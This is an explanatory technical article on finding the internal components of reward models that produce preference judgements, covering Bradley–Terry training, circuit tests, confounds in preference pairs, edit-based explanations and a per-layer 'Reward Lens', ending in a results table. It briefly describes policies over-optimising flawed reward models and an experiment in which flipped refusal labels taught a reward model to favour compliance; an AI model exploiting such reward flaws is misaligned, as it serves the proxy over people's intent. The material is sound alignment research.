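# Reward-model and preference-model circuits in language models: finding the internal components behind preference judgements

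## Reward models, preference pairs and circuits

A reward model is a language model that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers train it on human comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and training adjusts the network until the marked answer tends to score higher. The prompt and its two answers, one "chosen" and the other "rejected", form a preference pair. Some researchers call a reward model a "preference model". Developers mainly use the scores to train a second language model, which writes answers for users, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who study preference circuits look for the parts of a reward model that produce the preference.

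The reason to care is that RLHF optimises the second model for whatever the reward model in fact rewards, which need not be what people wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. They collected rankings from about 40 contractors, trained a reward model to predict those rankings, and then trained the answering model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) to maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty:

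$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, $\pi_{SFT}$ the policy before this stage and $\pi_{RL}$ the policy in training. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, and is meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Nothing in the formula refers to the contractors. If they preferred longer answers, and the reward model learned to score length, the policy is rewarded for length. Nadaf (2026), in a paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing the internals of reward models, writes that an optimised policy inherits a reward model's wrong preferences exactly, and often in amplified form. "Exactly" seems too strong, given the penalty, but the concern is broadly right.

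Accuracy on held-out preference pairs can't show which cues a reward model uses, because two models can pick the same winners using different cues. Examining the models' internals might show this, but few researchers have done so. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, note that earlier interpretability researchers mostly explained why a reward model gave a particular answer a high or low score, and rarely studied how the network represents what it rewards.

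### From language model to reward model

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) splits such a model into two parts. The backbone, nowadays a transformer, turns the sequence into a vector h. The unembedding matrix U turns h into a logit (a number) for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

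To make a reward model, developers throw away U and put a layer with a single output in its place:

$$r(x,y) = w_r \cdot h_{final} + b$$

The weight vector $w_r$, which later sections call the reward direction, has as many entries as h. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of two open reward models that Nadaf examined, it adds 4,096 weights to a network of about 8 billion. So nearly all the computation that determines the score happens in the backbone, which was first trained as an ordinary language model.

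The new layer usually takes its input at the last token, often a special end-of-sequence marker. In this type of transformer, the vector at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole answer. Anything the network computes in the middle of an answer, such as whether the second paragraph contains a false claim, therefore affects the score only if some component carries it forward to the last token.

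A reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer, and the term has that meaning below. ArmoRM, the other model in Nadaf's study, is a variant that scores 19 separate objectives and weights them differently from prompt to prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes outcome reward models, which estimate at every token whether the answer will end up correct, and process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning.

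### What training on pairs fixes, and what it leaves open

The standard training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. It assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, with r the reward, and dividing through gives

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

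The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})$$

If the chosen answer gets a reward of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1.5, the probability is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the rewards were swapped, the margin would be −1.5 and the loss about 1.70. If they were equal, the loss would be about 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is σ(margin) − 1, or about −0.18 at a margin of 1.5, so a pair that the model already separates well has only a weak effect on the weights.

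The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss as rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. Adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to both rewards would leave every comparison in the training data unchanged. A reward of 2.0 on a cooking question and 0.5 on a legal question therefore does not mean that the cooking answer is better, because training never compared them. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the rewards so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

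When searching for preference circuits, the margin, meaning the difference between the two answers' rewards, is a safer target to explain than the reward itself. A component that adds 3 points to both answers has a large effect on the reward but none on the preference.

The margin also measures the model's preference, which can differ from that of the people who labelled the pair. In the InstructGPT work, contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on labels from some of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other contractors' choices with 69.6%. A reward model will therefore prefer the "rejected" answer in a fair share of pairs, and a circuit for its preference has to account for those pairs too.

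### Heads, MLPs, neurons and the residual stream

Components inside the backbone communicate by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account that most circuit work still uses. Each token starts as a vector. The network then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Every sublayer takes the current vector as input, computes something, and adds its output back. The running total is the residual stream. At the last token, after all L layers, it equals

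$$h_{final} = h_{embed} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( attn_l + mlp_l \right)$$

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position j up to and including i. It extracts a vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the stream at each of these positions, forms the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at i. For example, a head acting at the last token of an answer might put most of its weight on an apology three sentences earlier and copy information about it to that last token.

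An MLP sublayer processes each token's vector separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the vector and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by that number. According to Elhage and colleagues, a sublayer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream.

The choice of unit greatly affects the size of the search. Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, each with between 234 and 1,188 components when the units were heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were neurons. Researchers also use features, which are directions in the stream that they take to stand for some property of the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, distinguishes heads and neurons, which are places in the architecture, from features, which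 are hypotheses about what the model uses.

The sum above is exact, but its terms are not independent. A late MLP's input includes the outputs of earlier heads, and a normalisation step rescales the stream before each sublayer, so removing one early component changes what many later ones compute.

### Circuits and three tests of them

A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made this precise by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry information between them. They defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for the behaviour. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the behaviour as the logit of the right name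 minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56, and traced it to 26 attention heads.

To run a circuit on its own, researchers must replace the outputs of the components outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, which removes the information about who did what but keeps the grammar. Setting the outputs to zero is simpler, but it gave them noisy results, and zero is an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never have received. The choice of replacement matters enough that *From Approximation to Emergence* includes "under specified interventions" in its definition of a circuit.

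The first test is faithfulness: the average score of the circuit alone, F(C), should be close to that of the whole model, F(M). The 26 heads reached 87% of the whole model's score. For a preference circuit, the natural score is the average reward margin. If a model's margin averaged 1.5 and a candidate circuit alone gave 1.2, the circuit would keep 80% of the model's margin.

An incomplete circuit can still be faithful. If a network contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits the other. The completeness criterion detects this by requiring the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same components are removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset K of the circuit. If K is the one mechanism in the circuit, removing it eliminates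 the behaviour in the circuit but not in the model. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but a search for the worst cases still found subsets K where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was at least as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone would not have shown that they were missing.

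Minimality tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary components. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that, once K is removed, removing v as well changes the score noticeably. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was as small as 1% of the original score.

Passing all three tests is still hard. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies them to the heads that let a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the relevant margin. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, presumably because some of the excluded heads worked against the behaviour. The paper concedes that its account does not meet the minimality standard of a sparse circuit.

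Another worry, which may be the most serious for preferences, is that a circuit can matter for a behaviour because it matters for everything the model does. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, then removed each circuit in turn. With circuits of heads and MLPs, under one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were far more specific, but the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. None of the six tasks was a preference judgement, but a claim to have found "the preference circuit" still needs a control task, because the same components might be involved in reading any long text.

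### Three kinds of model in which to look

Reward models, instruct policies and judge models can all make preference judgements, but the number to explain is different for each.

The reward model is the simplest case. It processes each answer in a separate run and gives it one reward, so the network never compares the two answers. The researcher subtracts one reward from the other afterwards, and this margin is the number to explain.

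An instruct policy is a language model tuned to follow instructions, often through RLHF, and it writes answers without scoring them. It still has its vocabulary output, so what it offers is the probability of an answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In practice one adds up logarithms:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The log-probability a policy assigns to an answer depends on the answer's length, so it doesn't measure quality. If every token has probability 0.5, an answer of 100 tokens gets a log-probability of about −69 and one of 200 tokens gets about −139. Subtracting the answer's log-probability under a reference model gives the implicit reward, one of several substitutes used when there is no separate reward model. Preference training has changed the policy's weights, but whether those weights now contain anything like a reward computation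 is an open empirical question.

A judge model is an instruct policy with a prompt that asks it to rate an answer or choose between two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known example from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which asks for a short explanation and then a verdict of "A", "B", or "C" for a tie. The natural quantity to measure is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" at the point where the verdict is due. Both answers are in the same context, so the comparison happens inside the network. Attention heads can in principle carry it out, and the order of the answers can distort it. With a prompt like MT-Bench's, the model writes its explanation before the verdict, so the components behind the final letter may do little more than copy a conclusion from that explanation.

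## What a preference pair isolates and what it confounds

To find the components behind a preference, a researcher runs the model on the chosen answer and on the rejected one, then looks for activity that differs between the runs and affects the margin between their scores. If the chosen answer is shorter, politer and more accurate, the resulting circuit will include components that respond to length, tone or accuracy. The search can show that an attention head raises the margin on this pair, but not which of the three differences the head responds to. The human label doesn't identify the difference either, because the model may prefer an answer for a different reason than the labeller did.

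### Natural pairs and minimal pairs

Feedback datasets mostly contain natural pairs: two answers that language models wrote to the same prompt, with no attempt to keep them alike. In a minimal pair, a researcher edits one attribute of an answer and leaves everything else alone. (Researchers tracing circuits in judge models have used minimal pairs too, as a later section describes.)

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" The chosen answer is "It is Canberra." The rejected one is an 80-word reply that names Sydney in bold and lists its sights in bullet points. Suppose a reward model gives the first 1.0 and the second 0.5. The margin of 0.5 looks like a weak preference for the truth. To find out what lies behind it, the researcher writes two more answers: "It is Sydney", and a long reply about Canberra with the same length and layout as the long one about Sydney. Suppose the four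 rewards (invented for this example) are:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Correctness adds 2.0 to the reward at either length, and a long answer scores 1.5 higher than a short one whether or not it is correct. The original margin of 0.5 was the correctness effect minus the length effect. A circuit search on that pair alone would have mixed components that track the fact with components that track length, even though they affect the margin in opposite directions. In real rewards, the two effects are unlikely to add this neatly. If correctness added 2.0 in short answers and only 0.5 in long ones, no single number would describe its effect.

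"Long" here still combines word count with formatting. The researcher can remove the bold and bullets and keep the words, but asterisks, dashes and line breaks are tokens too, so the plain version needs neutral filler to stay the same length. Swapping Canberra for Sydney also changes more than the truth of the answer, because the model may score one name higher than the other. The researcher can test for this with a second prompt, "What is the largest city in Australia?", which makes Sydney the correct answer and Canberra the wrong one. A component that favours Canberra under both prompts responds to the name, while one whose preference changes with the prompt responds to something closer to correctness.

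Edited pairs cover a narrow range of cases, so a circuit found using pairs about capital cities may have little to do with how the model scores a page of medical advice. It therefore makes sense to look for candidate components on minimal pairs and then check that they still matter on natural pairs.

### What researchers have found in feedback data

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven feedback datasets after filtering out questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and code. They converted each answer to a vector with a text-embedding model, subtracted one answer's vector from the other's in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. Each dataset's dictionary had 32 features, about four of which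 were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

A dataset's measurable preferences are the features on which its paired answers differ, and its expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer people picked. Measurable preferences limit any circuit search, because if both answers are always equally polite, no search on those pairs can find a circuit for politeness. The measurable preferences depend heavily on how the answers were generated. Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's creators sampled answers from 21 models, and the answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether they refuse. Community Alignment's creators prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ more in content, such as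 recommending luxury or budget options.

Preferences conflict across datasets. Holding the difference in length fixed, Movva and colleagues estimated that refusing a request lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbots. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the predicted win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. A "refusal circuit" traced on one dataset may therefore have the opposite effect on the margin in a model trained on another.

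Some features don't mean what their labels suggest. On Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability do 34 points worse, even though 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers thought it more likely that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Someone searching a reward model with these pairs could easily find a neuron that detects digressions and mislabel it as one that penalises environmentalism.

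These win rates are correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out, but one of their experiments shows that reward models do learn such features. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where one answer most clearly refused, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the swap and 25% for guessing. The features are also far from fully explaining the labels. They predicted people's choices with an average AUC (a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.672, while an ordinary reward model reached 0.766.

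Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested such predictions by training a model. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the pairs in Dolci, an open preference dataset, and grouped the features into clusters. For each subset of the pairs, they then measured which clusters were more active on the chosen side. Chosen answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features, so they compared each subset with the rest of the dataset rather than with zero. Then they trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The predicted shifts matched the actual shifts in the model's answers with an R² of 0.9. For predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data, R² was 0.58.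 Models seem to learn the systematic differences between the two sides, including unwanted ones. For example, some of Dolci's chosen answers comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model refused harmful requests less often than before.

Their attempts to remove single habits show that stylistic attributes are hard to separate. When they tried to keep the model from learning one of five attributes (bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules or tables), the other four usually declined as well. Classifiers for one attribute often behaved like classifiers for decorated text in general. A neuron that a circuit search labels "bold" could likewise be responding to decorated text in general.

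Other differences belong to the dataset more than to the answers. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM (57,900 pairs), and did the same for Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from five. They defined memorisation as a difference between two averages:

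$$\text{memorisation} = \overline{P}(\text{chosen preferred} \mid \text{pair in training}) - \overline{P}(\text{chosen preferred} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

A pair scores 0.5 if the model gets it right with probability 0.9 after training on it and 0.4 without it. The study then examined which of 84 annotated properties of the answers, along with the datasets' records of users and models, predicted these scores.

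In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain chatbots, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a different one. In Community Alignment, the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from users with at most secondary education. Nearly all of those users had joined in a second recruitment wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised a trait of that group. In both datasets, the models generalised readily to pairs where the longer or more compliant answer won, but had to memorise the exceptions. The estimates are noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair, and Verhoeven and colleagues stress that they describe associations, not the models' inner mechanisms. Still, they give circuit researchers reason to worry that a head that seems to detect quality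 is detecting the style of one chatbot.

The differences between the two answers in a pair also tend to come early. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of about 2 billion parameters on only the opening portion of both answers in each pair, then tested them on RewardBench. With pairs from the Skywork dataset, accuracy was 75.85% after training on full answers, 76.35% after training on the first 40% of each answer, and 69.92% after training on the first 25%. With pairs from RLHFlow, training on only the first half of each answer raised accuracy from 65.96% to 72.16%.

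Training on openings works about as well on this benchmark as training on full answers, but a reward model trained on full answers may still use the rest of them. Truncation also leaves length as a cue, since keeping the first 40% of answers of 200 and 100 tokens gives answers of 80 and 40. If natural pairs differ mainly in their openings, a circuit search that uses minimal pairs with an error in the last sentence may find components that contribute little to the margin on ordinary data.

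### Building pairs for a circuit search

These findings suggest that the two answers should have the same number of tokens; matching word counts is not enough. Reward models rely too much on length when judging unfamiliar pairs, and in an instruct policy every extra token lowers the answer's log-probability. The later experiments, which swap activations between the two runs, also need token positions that line up. Controlling for length statistically, as Movva and colleagues do, helps when analysing win rates, but a length-sensitive head can still respond to the difference in length.

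When an attribute can't be held constant, it should sit on the chosen side in half the pairs and on the rejected side in the other half. Let q be what correctness contributes to the margin and a what length contributes, with s equal to +1 if the correct answer is the longer one and −1 if it is the shorter:

$$\text{margin} = q + s \cdot a$$

In the Canberra example, the long correct answer beats the short wrong one by 3.5, and the short correct answer beats the long wrong one by 0.5. The average of these margins, 2.0, is q, the effect of correctness, and half their difference, 1.5, is a, the effect of length. The same arithmetic works for one component's contribution to the margin. If the correct answer were always the longer one, we could measure only the sum q + a, and we couldn't tell a length detector from a truth detector.

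Researchers must keep some pairs out of the search because the search produces false discoveries. In a network with 200,000 neurons, a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 2,000 neurons by chance. A random split of the pairs guards against these chance findings, but not against the effects of chatbot style or recruitment waves, which appear on both sides of the split. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend evaluating reward models on user groups or answer-writing models that were absent from training, and the same advice applies to circuits.

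It also matters whether the reward model was trained on the pairs under study. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the model did better on pairs it had trained on when the user's preference for the chosen answer was stronger, but the strength of preference made little difference on held-out pairs. A researcher who picks the clearest pairs from a model's training data to get a strong signal may be picking the ones it has memorised.

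Finally, the researcher should trace the circuit again on each half of the pairs, and again on paraphrases. Bhalla and colleagues split their data this way for feature clusters, keeping only effects that had the same sign in both halves. That is a weak test for a circuit, because noise passes it half the time, so comparing the components found in each half is more informative. Paraphrases catch errors that splitting misses. If every correct answer begins "It is", a component that depends on that opening will turn up in both halves, and only rewording the answers will reveal the dependence.

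### Testing a proposed reason by editing the answer

Edits can also test a hypothesis about why a reward model preferred an answer, before anyone looks inside the model. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) listed 15 attributes, such as correctness, verbosity and harmlessness. For each attribute, they had GPT-4o find the relevant words in an answer and use those words to guide a rewrite that made the chosen answer worse or the rejected answer better. They then compared each rewrite with the other, unedited answer. They called the rewrite a "counterfactual" if the reward model's preference flipped and a "semifactual" if it didn't. The share of comparisons that flip when an attribute changes measures the model's sensitivity to that attribute.

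Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred an answer that withheld information about the owner of a phone number. Edits to any of appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness or informativeness reversed the first model's preference, but only edits to sensitivity or informativeness reversed the second's. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the second model's preference had the more trustworthy basis.

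Across 150 test comparisons per dataset, the method found edits that flipped the preference from both sides in 69% of comparisons on harmlessness data, 80% on helpfulness data and 33% on HelpSteer2, whose answers are much longer. Flips are a coarse measure because an edit that shrinks a margin from 1.5 to 0.1 doesn't count, while a trivial edit can flip a nearly tied pair. *DynaCF* (2026) therefore records the change in the margin as well as the flip. It uses rewrites of the chosen answer that change formatting, verbosity or tone and are meant to preserve its content.

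*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the fixed list of attributes. It trained a language model to read a pair and propose reasons in its own words, then ran two tests on each reason: adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's reward. The evaluation used 300 unseen pairs, with three proposed reasons each. For one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, about half of the plausible reasons from the best explainer failed at least one test, even though the explainer had been trained against the reward model's own responses. Its pass rate was 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for the fixed-attribute method of Jiang and colleagues.

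One of their examples is a natural pair that happens to hold correctness constant. The prompt asks for v in 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where the answer is −1. One reply works through numbered steps to 24 and gets a reward of 4.8; the other just states 4 and gets 2.4. Both are wrong, so correctness can't explain the difference in reward. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first reply lowered its reward by 3.6 points.

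In these tests, an edit rarely changes only one attribute. Sometimes the attributes are logically connected. Adding worked steps to the wrong answer "v = 4", for example, requires either inventing false algebra or changing the answer. In other cases, the editor changes more than it should. In another example from He and colleagues, the prompt is "Why are waves always on land?" and the proposed reason for the preference is that the better answer invites the user to specify the type of wave. The editing model added this invitation to the worse answer by replacing its last sentence, an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The reward rose by 2.5 points. Deleting the invitation from the better answer lowered its reward by only 0.3, so much of the 2.5 may have come from removing the irrelevant question. Two language models rated the quality of such edits on 50 pairs, and their average scores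 were above 9 out of 10, which suggests that a high rating is weak evidence that an edit changed only the intended attribute.

The editing prompt in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) asks for a significant change to one attribute only, but the language model may still tidy the grammar or shift the tone. *RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy by rewriting the answer a second time to reverse the change. If the rewrites changed only the target attribute, rewards would return to their original level, so any gap reflects side effects of rewriting. The method then compares the once-rewritten answer with the twice-rewritten one, and these side effects largely cancel, provided that the two rewrites introduce similar errors. For a circuit search, those two versions should make a cleaner minimal pair than an original answer and its rewrite, because some components found with the latter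 pair may respond only to the editing model's prose.

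## Reading the preference along the reward direction

Once a researcher has a suitable pair, the quickest way to look for the components behind the margin is to add up what each contributes, which takes only one run per answer.

### Splitting the margin into contributions

Leave normalisation aside for a moment. Replacing $h_{final}$ in the reward formula with the sum of the embedding and the sublayer outputs gives

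$$r = w_r \cdot h_{embed} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( w_r \cdot attn_l + w_r \cdot mlp_l \right) + b$$

Each term is one component's contribution to the reward. Subtracting the rejected answer's terms from the chosen answer's cancels b and leaves

$$\text{margin} = \sum_c w_r \cdot (c_{chosen} - c_{rejected})$$

where c runs over the embedding and all the sublayers. Nadaf calls this component attribution. A model with 32 layers has 65 terms. An attention sublayer's output is itself a sum over heads, so the split can continue down to single heads, though Nadaf's results are for whole sublayers.

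An invented reward model has two layers, a two-dimensional residual stream, $w_r = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.1$. Both answers end with the same marker, so the last token's embedding is the same in both runs.

| Component | Output, chosen | Output, rejected | Contribution, chosen | Contribution, rejected | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
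| Attention 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MLP 1 | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Attention 2 | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| MLP 2 | (0.5, 0.0) | (0.1, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The chosen answer's contributions add up to 1.9 and the rejected answer's to 0.4. Adding b gives rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, a margin of 1.5.

The first attention sublayer contributes nothing to this margin, even though its output differs between the answers by (0.2, 0.4). That difference is at a right angle to $w_r$, since 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0. The second layer can still use the difference as input, and may depend on it for the whole 1.7 that the layer adds to the margin. Attribution would credit all 1.7 to the second layer. This is one reason attribution failed to predict which components matter causally in Nadaf's experiments, which the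 next section covers. On the library's page, Nadaf recommends it for exploration only.

### The final normalisation

Real reward models normalise the final vector before the reward output. Llama models, on which both Skywork and ArmoRM are built, divide the vector by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiply each entry by a learned weight. The learned weights are the same for every input, so they can be merged into $w_r$. The scale σ can't, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain, because it depends on the input. The reward is therefore

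$$r = \frac{1}{\sigma} \, w_r \cdot h_{final} + b$$

In the two-layer example, the final vectors are (1.5, 1.1) and (0.7, 1.0), so σ is 1.32 for the chosen answer and 0.86 for the rejected one. The rewards become 1.54 and 0.56, and the margin shrinks from 1.5 to 0.98. The decomposition stays exact as long as each contribution is divided by its own answer's σ. Although the embedding is identical in both runs, it now contributes 0.08 to the chosen answer's reward and 0.12 to the rejected answer's, and so −0.04 to the margin.

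A component's contribution also no longer equals the amount the reward would fall if the component were removed, even if every other component's output stayed the same. MLP 2 contributes 1.0/1.32 = 0.76 to the chosen answer's reward. Subtracting its output from the final vector makes the vector shorter, which lowers σ and scales up everything that remains, so the reward falls by only 0.59.

Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they compared its contribution at a fixed σ with the actual change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and recomputed σ. Across 1,000 sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the actual change (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The discrepancy disappeared after they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation. The figure may be quite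 different for a reward model, since GPT-2 is an older language model that predicts tokens from a vocabulary, but the mechanism is the same.

Nadaf treats the normalisation as part of $w_r$ for analysis. The library projects the unscaled stream onto $w_r$, while the model still normalises the stream when it computes the reward. According to the paper, the library's cleanest correctness check is that the contributions plus b match the model's reward to floating-point precision. That match is hard to reconcile with projecting the unscaled stream unless σ happens to be 1. The ranking of components within one answer is unaffected because they all share the same σ, but the absolute sizes of the contributions, and of differences between answers, deserve some caution.

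### The Reward Lens

The running total in the table is also a measurement in its own right. Nadaf's Reward Lens applies the reward output to the stream after each layer, as if the network had stopped there:

$$\text{lens}_l = w_r \cdot h_l + b$$

The idea comes from the "logit lens", which applies a language model's vocabulary output to its intermediate layers. For a preference pair, the relevant measure is the chosen answer's lens value minus the rejected answer's. In the example, this difference is −0.2 after layer 1 and 1.5 after layer 2.

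Nadaf defines the crystallisation depth as the first layer at which this difference reaches half its final value, with the same sign, expressed as a fraction of the network's depth. Half of 1.5 is 0.75, so the example crystallises at layer 2. If the final difference is about zero, the depth is undefined. Only the first crossing counts, so the difference may fall below half again in later layers.

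Nothing in the network applies $w_r$ to the vector after layer 1, so the −0.2 there doesn't establish an early preference for the rejected answer. The information that later produces the preference may already be present in another direction, as it is in the output of Attention 1. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model without a reward output. The study fitted a separate linear probe (a weighted sum of the vector's entries that predicts the model's preferences) at each layer. Probes at layer 2 already reached a correlation of about 0.6, and accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the network, but the direction the probes used only settled from about layer 26. Projecting early layers onto the late direction would have missed much of the preference information in them. A late crystallisation depth may therefore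 mean only that the network is late to represent its preference along the reward direction.

### ArmoRM has no single reward direction

Skywork has one weight vector, so the choice of direction is obvious. ArmoRM has 19, one for each rating it predicts, such as helpfulness, correctness and code readability. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a linear layer to predict these ratings from the backbone of an existing reward model. A small network called the gate takes the vector at the last token of the prompt and returns 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which set how much each rating counts. Safety, for example, can count for more when a prompt invites an unsafe answer.

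Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, so the designers also subtracted a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity rating from each of them, choosing the multiple that removed the correlation on a reference dataset. Writing $w_i$ for the direction of rating i and $g_i(x)$ for its weight on prompt x, the effective reward direction is

$$w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x) \left( w_i - \lambda_i w_{verbosity} \right)$$

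This direction changes with the prompt, but both answers in a preference pair share the same w(x) because the gate does not take the answer as input. A researcher could compute w(x) for each pair and decompose that pair's margin exactly as in Skywork.

Nadaf instead used the plain average of the 19 directions, acknowledging that this is an approximation and that the effective direction varies across inputs. The average gives every rating a weight of 1/19, or about 0.05, on every prompt, so the five ratings for code make up about a quarter of the total even when the prompt has nothing to do with code. The average also rewards verbosity, which the actual model can penalise. On the model's download page, Wang, Xiong and colleagues report a verbosity weight of −0.11 for a request for synonyms of "beautiful".

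The largest weight in that example, 0.20, is on code complexity, even though the text being judged is a list of synonyms. Presumably that rating measures something broader than its name suggests. Analysing the 19 directions one by one would avoid the averaging problem, but a researcher would still have to find out what each direction measures.

### Results for Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf ran the Reward Lens on about 695 pairs from RewardBench for each model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The table gives each model's average crystallisation depth, with the standard deviation across pairs, and the average size of the final difference in that model's own units.

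| Pairs | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final difference | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
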